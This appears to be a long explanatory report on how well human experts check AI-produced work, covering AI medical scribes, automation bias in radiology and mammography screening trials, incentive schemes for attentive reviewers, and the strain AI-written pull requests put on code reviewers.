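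In the Stanford data, the median note written with a scribe had about 8,600 characters, or some 1,400 words. Reading it all would take about six minutes at an ordinary 240 words a minute, but the median time spent on documentation during the shift was two and a half minutes. So physicians probably did not read most notes from beginning to end. This does not necessarily mean they were careless. Part of an emergency note is template text and test results, which physicians have little reason to reread, and notes written without a scribe were about as long and took only a minute more. The measured time also left out some silent reading.

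Physicians left 14.9% of the notes in the UC Davis pilot unedited. If they did so regardless of whether a note contained an error, 5.3% of those unedited notes would contain a potentially serious one. That is about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545 in the pilot. Any errors left in edited notes would add to that total.

But physicians would also edit lightly if the drafts were good. About a third of the rated drafts had a fault worth correcting, and physicians edited 85% of the notes for which there are data, so they may have fixed every serious error and left alone only the notes that were already fine. The pilot did not link the error ratings to the editing figures, so nobody can tell whether they did.

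A scribe can also save a minute per note even when physicians check its work carefully, because typing 200 words takes five minutes at 40 words a minute and reading them takes less than one. If physicians read less carefully as they came to trust the scribe, frequent users should save noticeably more time per note than occasional users. At Stanford, frequent users saved 72 seconds and occasional users saved 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

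Most of the saved minute probably comes from less typing. The message experiment is good evidence that physicians miss errors in AI drafts, but it does not show that the time saving depends on missing them. The saving is so small that a modest increase in v, the checking cost in the break-even formula, would cancel it. None of the trials measured d, the detection rate.

Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five scribes described earlier, told Federal Practitioner that researchers had not yet studied the edited note that enters the patient's record. For *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, researchers at St Vincent's Hospital in Melbourne gathered the transcript, the uncorrected AI note and the final note from each consultation over four weeks in 2025. Independent graders can compare these documents to list the errors in each AI draft and count how many the physician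 removed.

To find out whether the time saved comes from skipped checks, researchers would also need to vary how thoroughly physicians check drafts. They could randomly assign some physicians to confirm every diagnosis, drug and planned test against the transcript before signing, and let others review drafts as they normally do. If the thorough group had far fewer errors but saved no time, the saving had come from skipped checks. If both groups had about the same number of errors, ordinary review was already good enough. A third group could write their own notes without a scribe, and graders could check those notes against recordings of the visits to see how many errors physicians make themselves.

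### After the signature

Other people start to rely on a note as soon as the physician signs it. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how an error left in the note can spread. Another clinician may act on the note, and its text may be copied into later notes or summarized in referral letters. Billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may also draw on it. If the draft left out the patient's shortness of breath, the next clinician may never learn of it. A wrong dose may reappear in the next medication list.

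If the physician had signed the UC Davis draft without adding the missing CT scan, a colleague seeing the patient a month later would have had no reason to look for the result. If the colleague had then copied the old assessment into a new note, both notes would have lacked the scan, and an AI summary of the record would probably have left it out too. The omission gets harder to catch each time it is copied, because each later reader knows less about the original conversation.

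A false statement becomes more convincing each time it is copied into another note. A diagnosis of diabetes that appears in five notes looks like established history, even if all five come from one faulty draft. Correcting the first note doesn't correct the other four or take the patient off a list for diabetic eye screening.

Sorin and Klang acknowledge that copying and pasting spread errors long before AI, and they give no figures on how often AI scribe errors spread. They propose that researchers follow errors from the visit through the draft, the signed note and later documents, and record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. Without such figures, nobody can say how much harm a missed error in a note does on average. The physician who signed the note saves a minute, but many of the consequences of a missed error fall on the patient and on clinicians who were not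 at the visit.

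## Radiology: how often experts catch the machine's mistakes

The trials of AI scribes could not measure the detection rate because nobody had listed the errors in the drafts. Errors are easier to identify in radiology. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, two years of follow-up can show whether a mammogram that looked clear really was, and an experimenter can plant mistakes in a draft and count how many the reviewer misses.

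Hospitals mainly use AI on medical images to flag suspicious spots, draft the written report, or replace one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram in many screening programs. Language models can also proofread reports that radiologists have written. A false flag is fairly easy to check because it points to a particular place on the image, but when the software misses a tumour, it gives the radiologist no prompt to look there. When AI replaces one of the two mammogram readers, its mistakes show up as disagreements with the human reader, unless both make the same mistake.

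### How much time drafts save

At Northwestern University's health system, Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported from an AI draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the AI tool. The average time per X-ray fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8. Radiologists without the tool did not speed up over the same period.

The words the radiologists added, deleted or replaced came to 31% of the draft's length for the median chest X-ray and 63% for other parts of the body. Tim Burdick guessed that drafted patient messages help substantially only when clinicians change less than 30% of the text, but that limit does not seem to hold for X-ray reports, perhaps because they are short and formulaic.

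The finished reports were probably about as accurate as before. Other radiologists graded 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. But the study had no random assignment, and the graders agreed unanimously on only 61% of reports, so they could have missed a small decline. The detection rate is also unknown, because nobody counted the errors in the drafts before the radiologists edited them.

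In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) tested draft reports that GPT-4 wrote for 20 chest CT scans, with one to three errors deliberately planted in half of the drafts. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with ordinary templates to 435 with the AI drafts. An experienced radiologist judged the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 serious errors in those that began as AI drafts, against 0.38 in those that began as templates.

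Only three people took part, two of them still in training, and they produced 59 usable reports. One of the three was slower on average with the drafts. With so few reports, the study could have missed even a substantial rise in errors. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, right or wrong, which would have helped the participants notice invented findings but not omissions.

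*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest time saving, from a hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided and then, after a four-week break, reported the same X-rays with a tool that turned AI findings into a report. The median time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for X-rays that the AI classed as normal.

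The radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases but added a missing one in only 3.1%. The software may have raised many false alarms and missed very little, or the radiologists, with 12 seconds for an apparently normal X-ray, may have seldom looked for what it missed. Sridharan and colleagues studied speed and did not compare the reports with confirmed diagnoses, so their data fit both explanations.

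### When flags add work

Even a wrong flag takes time, because the radiologist has to look at the spot and decide that it is harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment with British mammogram readers in which the median reading took 25 seconds when the software flagged nothing and 34 seconds when it raised four or more flags.

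In routine hospital work, AI flags can shorten or lengthen the time it takes to draft a report. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, analyzed 185,044 CT reports from two Beijing hospitals that installed software to mark lung nodules. They compared chest scans with scans of other body parts, which the software did not affect. Across both hospitals, drafting a chest report took 0.86 minutes longer than it would have without the software. One hospital saved 1.37 minutes per report, while the other took 0.90 minutes longer, a difference that could be chance. The hospital that saved time had installed the software more than two years earlier and saved more in the second year than in the first, so practice may explain part of the gap. These figures cover the junior radiologist's drafting time but not the senior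 radiologist's review.

The share of flags that are false depends largely on how rare the disease is. Suppose 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the software flags 90% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy women. It will produce about 5 correct flags and 50 false ones. If each false flag takes a minute to rule out, the radiologist spends roughly ten minutes on false alarms for each cancer the software flags.

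A hospital can reduce this work by limiting what the software looks for. Huang and colleagues also tested an alert for collapsed lungs, which ran without notifying anyone. They designed it to ignore patients whose collapsed lung was expected or too small to matter. It raised 78 alerts in 97,651 X-rays, about one a day, and 56 of them were correct. However, it missed 9 of the 33 cases that met its criteria and had led a radiologist to contact the treating team.

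Specialists may be especially bothered by false alarms. In the survey *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, neuroradiologists were more likely than other radiologists to think that the time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefit of a tool that detects bleeding in the brain. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so it is only weak evidence.

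### Following a wrong suggestion

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, includes cases where people stop looking because a machine raised no alarm. In the best-known test in radiology, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

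Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Correct suggestions helped readers, which accounts for part of each gap, so the gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that nothing was at stake for a patient and that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than radiologists would see in practice. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

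Newer experiments suggest that experience protects readers better than older ones indicated. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test with nine readers and 20 brain scans, some of which carried false AI findings. In 30 readings of scans with false findings, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The groups were tiny, but if experience protects readers, any loss of skill among people who train with AI would make automation bias worse.

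Wrong AI advice can also lower accuracy by less than correct advice raises it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 for students) when it was wrong. Based on the overall figures, the AI would have to be wrong in nearly three quarters of cases before it lowered average accuracy. Hospitals should still consider which errors the AI adds and which it prevents, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary second scan.

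### Missing what the AI missed

In the British experiment, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening program read 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to flag. The median reader found 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the tool.

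False flags did not do the same damage as missing flags. On healthy mammograms where the tool had flagged something, readers correctly cleared 39% of cases when they saw the flags and 21% when they didn't, according to AuntMinnie. Readers seem able to examine a flagged spot and reject it, but when a flag is missing, they have no particular spot to examine.

Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers moved their gaze slightly less when the tool had missed a cancer, at 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the 32-point drop in detection. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and assumed it was harmless because the tool hadn't flagged it. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the study had ten readers and 14 cancers. The researchers also chose an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong.

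Warning people about automation bias may not be enough. Sánchez describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had all had 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who received language-model suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring physicians to form their own opinion first did not improve their oversight.

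Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice lowered physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. Radiologists may be warier of AI than of colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the odds of a second reader correcting a wrong first opinion on a mammogram were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI as when it came from a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

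### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), MIT economist Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors showed radiologists chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnoses on average, but the predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

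Agarwal and co-authors found two mistakes behind this. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general model around correlation neglect, in which the benefit of AI depends partly on how much information it adds to what the person already has.

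Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, and a certain shadow on the X-ray is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of pneumonia at 40%. If the AI also reports pneumonia, but only because of the same shadow, the chance is still 40%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as separate evidence of the same strength will put it at 80%.

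Radiologists underweight AI in this experiment and follow it too readily in others. The two findings are compatible, because a reader can ignore good advice in one case and accept bad advice in the next. Readers lack a way to tell whether the advice is good. Agreement with the AI can also make them more confident without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, when radiology residents kept their rating of a mammogram but changed their confidence in it, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

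Agarwal and co-authors conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

### Why rare errors are harder to find

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. People who almost never find a target learn to answer "nothing there" sooner. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

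Radiologists miss more cancers when they seldom see them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancers are very rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a session where half of the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

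Automation bias depends on what the machine shows the reader, while the prevalence effect would occur even without a machine. AI drafts can produce both, because as a model improves, its errors become rarer and readers have more reason to trust it. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore warns that the effort of judging AI output may fall mainly because reviewers check less. The prevalence experiments involved searching pictures, so applying their results to errors in text is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. If it holds, experiments with many planted errors, such as those by Dratsch and Chen, may overstate how well readers catch the much rarer errors of everyday work.

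### What one caught error costs

In the break-even formula's notation, checking N drafts at v minutes each takes N·v minutes and catches N·e·d serious errors, so catching each one takes v/(e·d) minutes. The table applies this to a hypothetical three-minute check.

| Drafts with a serious error (e) | Detection rate (d) | Drafts checked per error caught | Minutes per error caught | Residual error rate |
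|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 2% |
| 1% | 80% | 125 | 375 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 200 | 600 | 0.5% |

When errors fall from 10% of drafts to 1% and the reviewer's detection rate drops from 80% to 50%, the share of drafts with an uncaught error falls from 2% to 0.5%, so patients are exposed to a quarter as many errors. But catching each error now takes ten hours of an expert's time instead of 37.5 minutes, or 16 times as long. Most of that increase comes from errors being ten times rarer, and the reviewer's weaker attention multiplies it by a further 1.6. Weaker attention also leaves 2.5 times as many errors in the finished work as there would be if the reviewer still caught 80%.

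Spending ten hours to catch one error is worthwhile if missing it would waste about 17 hours of other people's time. If it would waste only one hour, the hospital would do better to stop checking. Day to day, worthwhile and pointless checking feel the same to a reviewer who reads 200 drafts to find one mistake and never learns about the one that got through.

### Paying people to stay attentive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that keeping reviewers attentive becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. An employer can usually see whether the finished work is right, but not how carefully the reviewer checked it. If the employer therefore pays a bonus for each correct item, a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects the bonus whenever the AI was right. A careful check earns extra money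 only when the AI was wrong and the reviewer notices.

Suppose a careful check takes effort worth $5 to the reviewer and catches 80% of errors. If one draft in ten is wrong, checking raises the chance of a bonus by eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $62.50 to make the effort worthwhile. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, the bonus must be at least $625, and the employer has to pay it for nearly every draft because nearly all are correct. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational employer may instead delay adopting better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

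Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove more generally that when payment depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This includes payment rules that use random spot checks or bonuses for high overall accuracy, and a better rule of this kind can at best slow the growth.

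Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If 5% of drafts contain a planted error, a bonus of $125 for each one caught makes the same $5 check worthwhile, and the average cost is $5 per draft however good the AI becomes. Planted errors should also weaken the prevalence effect, because reviewers would find errors more often. They have to resemble the AI's natural mistakes, or reviewers will learn to look only for planted ones. A hospital would also have to keep planted errors out of patients' records.

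The reviewer in these models cares only about money and effort, whereas a radiologist also has a conscience, a licence to protect and a fear of lawsuits. But as errors become rarer, a skipped check is less likely to lead to a lawsuit, so the threat of one weakens as an incentive, just as a bonus does. Conscience is a stronger objection to the models, though even conscientious radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

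Some evidence from outside medicine suggests that better AI makes people less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés with an algorithm's help. Recruiters given a better algorithm put in less effort and judged the applicants less accurately than those given a worse one.

### The Swedish mammography trial

So far the evidence suggests that experts are poor at catching a machine's mistakes and get worse as the machine improves. The best evidence against this comes from a randomized trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI.

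In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read each mammogram, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, which was almost the same size. The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group, and the false-positive rate was practically the same. Radiologists therefore did about 181 readings for each cancer found with AI, compared with about 419 in standard screening.

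A screening method that finds more cancers may still miss dangerous ones, so the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after radiologists have cleared a mammogram. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers and standard screening 73.8%. Both cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

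The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and narrowly did so. Interval cancers are also an imprecise measure of reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. The other cancers were invisible even in hindsight or had not yet developed.

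Nobody yet knows whether the extra detections save lives. Some of the extra tumours were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never have caused harm. Radiologists found 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the standard group, although about half of the increase were high-grade tumours, which are more worrying.

Studies in other countries also found higher cancer detection with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after radiologists in Denmark's program began using AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and their reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, the rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons were not randomized, so they are weaker evidence than MASAI.

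A Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, went further and replaced one of the two readers with AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection was at least as good as with two radiologists. However, 38% more cases went to arbitration, in which radiologists discuss mammograms that the two readers disagree about. This extra discussion offset some of the reading work that the AI saved.

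### Why it worked

MASAI did not measure how often radiologists catch AI errors, so it does not show that they are good at it. They may have overlooked many of the cancers that the software scored too low, as the readers in Chen's experiment did. AI can still improve screening if such cancers are few. Suppose the AI misses one cancer in ten, and readers become 32 percentage points worse at finding those cancers because the AI did not flag them. That lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. A gain of about 4 points on the other nine tenths raises it by about 3.6 points, which more than offsets the loss.

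The researchers could judge whether this trade-off was worthwhile because, two years later, they knew which of the women had developed cancer, regardless of the radiologists' and the software's assessments. A clinic that buys an AI scribe can't check its notes this way because it has no register of the symptoms they left out.

Every case also involved the same kind of image and the same decision, whether to call the woman back. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in such tasks because a radiologist can easily check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In another trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who had GPT-4 could not tell when to believe it. Sánchez's explanation fits both results, but neither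 trial tested it.

Finally, MASAI used the software's score to decide which mammograms got a second reader, so radiologists did not have to judge that themselves. The trial tested this rule along with the software. In a Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of the software used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so the rule would have sent most of them to a second reader. It also gave a 10 to about 45% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed.

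Sorting mammograms this way also changes how common cancer is in each pile. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a higher share of cancers may unconsciously shift how readily radiologists call a mammogram suspicious. In the high-scoring pile, this should work against the prevalence effect. Readers of the low-scoring pile may become less alert, but that pile contains few cancers to miss.

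Such a rule needs retesting when the software changes. A newer version gave 93.5% of the same Norwegian screen-detected cancers a score of 10, but it gave that score to no more of the interval cancers than the older version did. The newer version is probably better, but a hospital that installs it will send a different set of mammograms to a second reader than was sent in the Swedish trial.

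## Code review: how the work shifts from authors to senior engineers

A physician who skims an AI-drafted note saves their own time, but when a programmer asks an AI agent for a code change, a colleague usually has to check the result. The programmer saves time and can therefore send out more changes with little effort, but each one takes up some of a colleague's time.

### What a reviewer does

When an author opens a pull request, one or more colleagues read the changed lines, comment on anything they question, and wait for an answer or a revision before approving or rejecting the change. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a lighter successor to formal inspections, which involved meetings and assigned roles. Reviewers find defects and learn what is happening in the codebase, and authors learn from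 the comments.

A pull request can look right on its own and still damage code elsewhere. One engineer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the problem it targeted but would have disrupted how people view their mail about 99% of the time. The team noticed only after merging it. Another engineer works in a repository of more than 22,000 projects, where an AI agent may not discover that one of them already handles the same problem. An old codebase contains both outdated and current ways of doing things, and an agent may copy either.

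Code can pass its tests and still contain such mistakes. To catch them, the reviewer needs to know how the parts of the system depend on each other and which parts the team is trying to replace. Engineers build that knowledge over years, partly by reviewing other people's code, so much of the reviewing falls to senior engineers.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that code review used to keep pace with code writing only by luck, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent writes a thousand lines in less time than a person takes to read a paragraph. It also usually discards its reasoning after writing the code, though Osmani notes that a tool could save it for the reviewer.

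### Copilot's first year

GitHub released a limited preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021, with official support for five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) used this release as a natural experiment in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*. They measured how activity changed in projects written in the supported languages, then subtracted the change over the same period in projects in other languages, such as C# and Java. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affected all the projects alike. They chose open-source projects owned by Microsoft, GitHub's parent company, because contributors to those projects were the most likely to have early access.

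Over the following year, projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison predicted. Authors also had to add 2.4% more follow-up commits (saved sets of changes) to bring the same number of pull requests up to standard.

The gains went mostly to less active contributors. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Core developers, defined as the most active quarter, made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Xu and colleagues estimate that each core developer did about ten more reviews and made 164 fewer commits a year.

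The rise in reviewing is statistically much weaker than the fall in commits. A rise that large would occur by chance about 9 times in 100 even if Copilot had changed nothing. The ten extra reviews can hardly explain the fall in commits, since each would have had to displace 16 commits. Core developers also opened about as many pull requests as before, so they may partly have grouped the same work into fewer commits.

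Some of the pattern may have nothing to do with Copilot. The researchers grouped people by their earlier activity, and unusually active people tend to slow down afterwards, while inactive ones have more room to speed up. The published model does not separately adjust for how the most active contributors in the other languages changed, so the estimated effect of Copilot may include some of this ordinary drift.

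The tool is also old. Copilot in 2021 ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and suggested code as the programmer typed, while agents now write whole pull requests. Nobody recorded which contributors used Copilot, either. The study is useful as early evidence that AI can help newcomers contribute more while experienced developers write less, but its percentages are a poor guide to the effects of current tools.

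### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

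The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers compared each developer's output with their earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month, and attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to the developer's own use of AI. Output also rose for everyone in early 2026, and the researchers could not tell how much of that rise came from AI.

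Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews, in which a person writes at least one comment, fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. In both periods, about half of all pull requests received a *silent approval*, meaning approval without a written comment.

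These shares understate the change because the company handled about 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 it handled before the mandate. The table converts the shares into approximate numbers.

| Human review | Before | April 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 | 26 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 | 96 |
| None | 11 | 99 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 310 | 210 |

People wrote comments on only about one in eight of the additional pull requests. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many without comment.

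A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, especially if an AI reviewer had already dealt with the small faults. The company's records don't show whether this happened or the reviewer just clicked quickly. But a reviewer who has twice as many changes to check in the same hours has half as long for each. On Lijo's proposed search curve, halving the time would cut a detection rate of 80% to about 55%. He and colleagues measured neither the hours nor the detection rate, so this is only a rough indication of how large the effect could be.

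When people properly reviewed AI-written changes, those changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision, so reviewers probably spent the extra time understanding the code rather than waiting for repeated fixes.

Changes that received written comments also waited in a longer queue. Before output rose sharply, nine in ten of them cleared the queue within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The wait across all pull requests recovered more fully because more of them skipped the queue.

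Senior engineers at the company gained from AI as well as junior ones. Adopting it raised output by 27% among ordinary engineers, 42% among senior engineers and 86% among managers, though the difference between the first two groups could be chance. So many of the people with more code to review were also producing more for others to review. The researchers did not break down reviewing by seniority.

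The age of the code mattered more. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. Knowledge of the whole system matters most in old code, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

This was one enthusiastic company that put no limit on what engineers could spend on AI. Other companies will probably see smaller gains in output, and perhaps less strain on reviewers.

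### What reverts and bug fixes can show

He and colleagues found no increase in how much code engineers had to undo or repair, though an increase would be expected if thinner review had let many more faults through. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

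This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If many of the unreviewed changes had broken the product straight away, engineers would have noticed and reverted them.

The revert rate is poor evidence about problems that emerge slowly. Engineers revert a change only after they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide that undoing the change is easier than repairing it. They seldom revert a change that duplicates existing code or makes later work harder. The two-week test misses repairs by colleagues, repairs in other repositories and problems that surface after two weeks. The company may also have used AI for its safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it is.

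The number of reverts can grow even when their share of pull requests stays steady. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests of all kinds rose by a factor of 1.8. Bug fixes grew fastest, by a factor of 2.6. The researchers had no record of when each bug arose, so they could not tell whether engineers were clearing old faults or repairing new AI-written code. If they were mostly repairing new code, part of the reported increase in output came from fixing earlier mistakes, because each repair counted as another merged pull request.

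### What reviewers report

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review loads. They then surveyed a random sample of the company's developers in July and August 2026 and received 2,590 usable responses, from about 9% of the people they emailed. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Each question in the table asked whether a problem had become more or less common since AI-assisted coding began, and only 242 to 317 people answered each one.

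| Problem during review | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The author's revisions did not address the comments | 24% | 31% |
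| The description did not give the needed context | 20% | 47% |

Fifty-six percent of respondents also felt more mentally drained by review than before, while 24% disagreed. Keeping up with the volume was harder for 56% and easier for 22%.

The interviews help explain why. One engineer, who had tried to coach an agent through the colleague using it, complained of "zero responsibility on the authors". Another said of hurried authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". A third used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely than an intern's, but now has to treat both alike because nobody can tell how much of the code the colleague examined.

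AI review tools had not solved the problem of volume. The four fifths of respondents who had used AI to review code found it slightly harder to keep up than the rest did, perhaps because overloaded reviewers have the most reason to try such tools.

Even so, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their own reviews, and 4% thought it had lowered it. On speed, 68% thought AI had made their reviews faster and 11% thought it had made them slower. Reviewers can work faster and still struggle to keep up. If AI cuts the time per review by a quarter but the number of reviews doubles, the total time still rises by half. However, respondents were judging their own work, and nobody counted the errors they missed.

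Respondents agreed by 71% to 14% that their reviews had shifted towards larger questions such as design and intent. Some interviewees credited AI with removing the small faults first. A senior engineer who no longer has to point out naming mistakes can spend that time on questions that only someone who knows the system can judge.

Interviewees described authors who ignored feedback and agents that repeated old mistakes, but survey respondents reported both problems less often than before AI. The interviewees were senior people with heavy review loads. Newman and colleagues suggest that such people may run into careless authors more often, though some interviewees also worked on old code that AI handles badly. If the suggestion is right, an average across all developers understates the burden on the few who review the most.

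Reviewers may also be getting less out of the work. In the survey, 62% of respondents agreed that review felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. One interviewee, whose comments go straight into colleagues' agents, said "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs". A junior engineer who forwards comments without absorbing them isn't learning to review.

### Maintainers and the cURL reports

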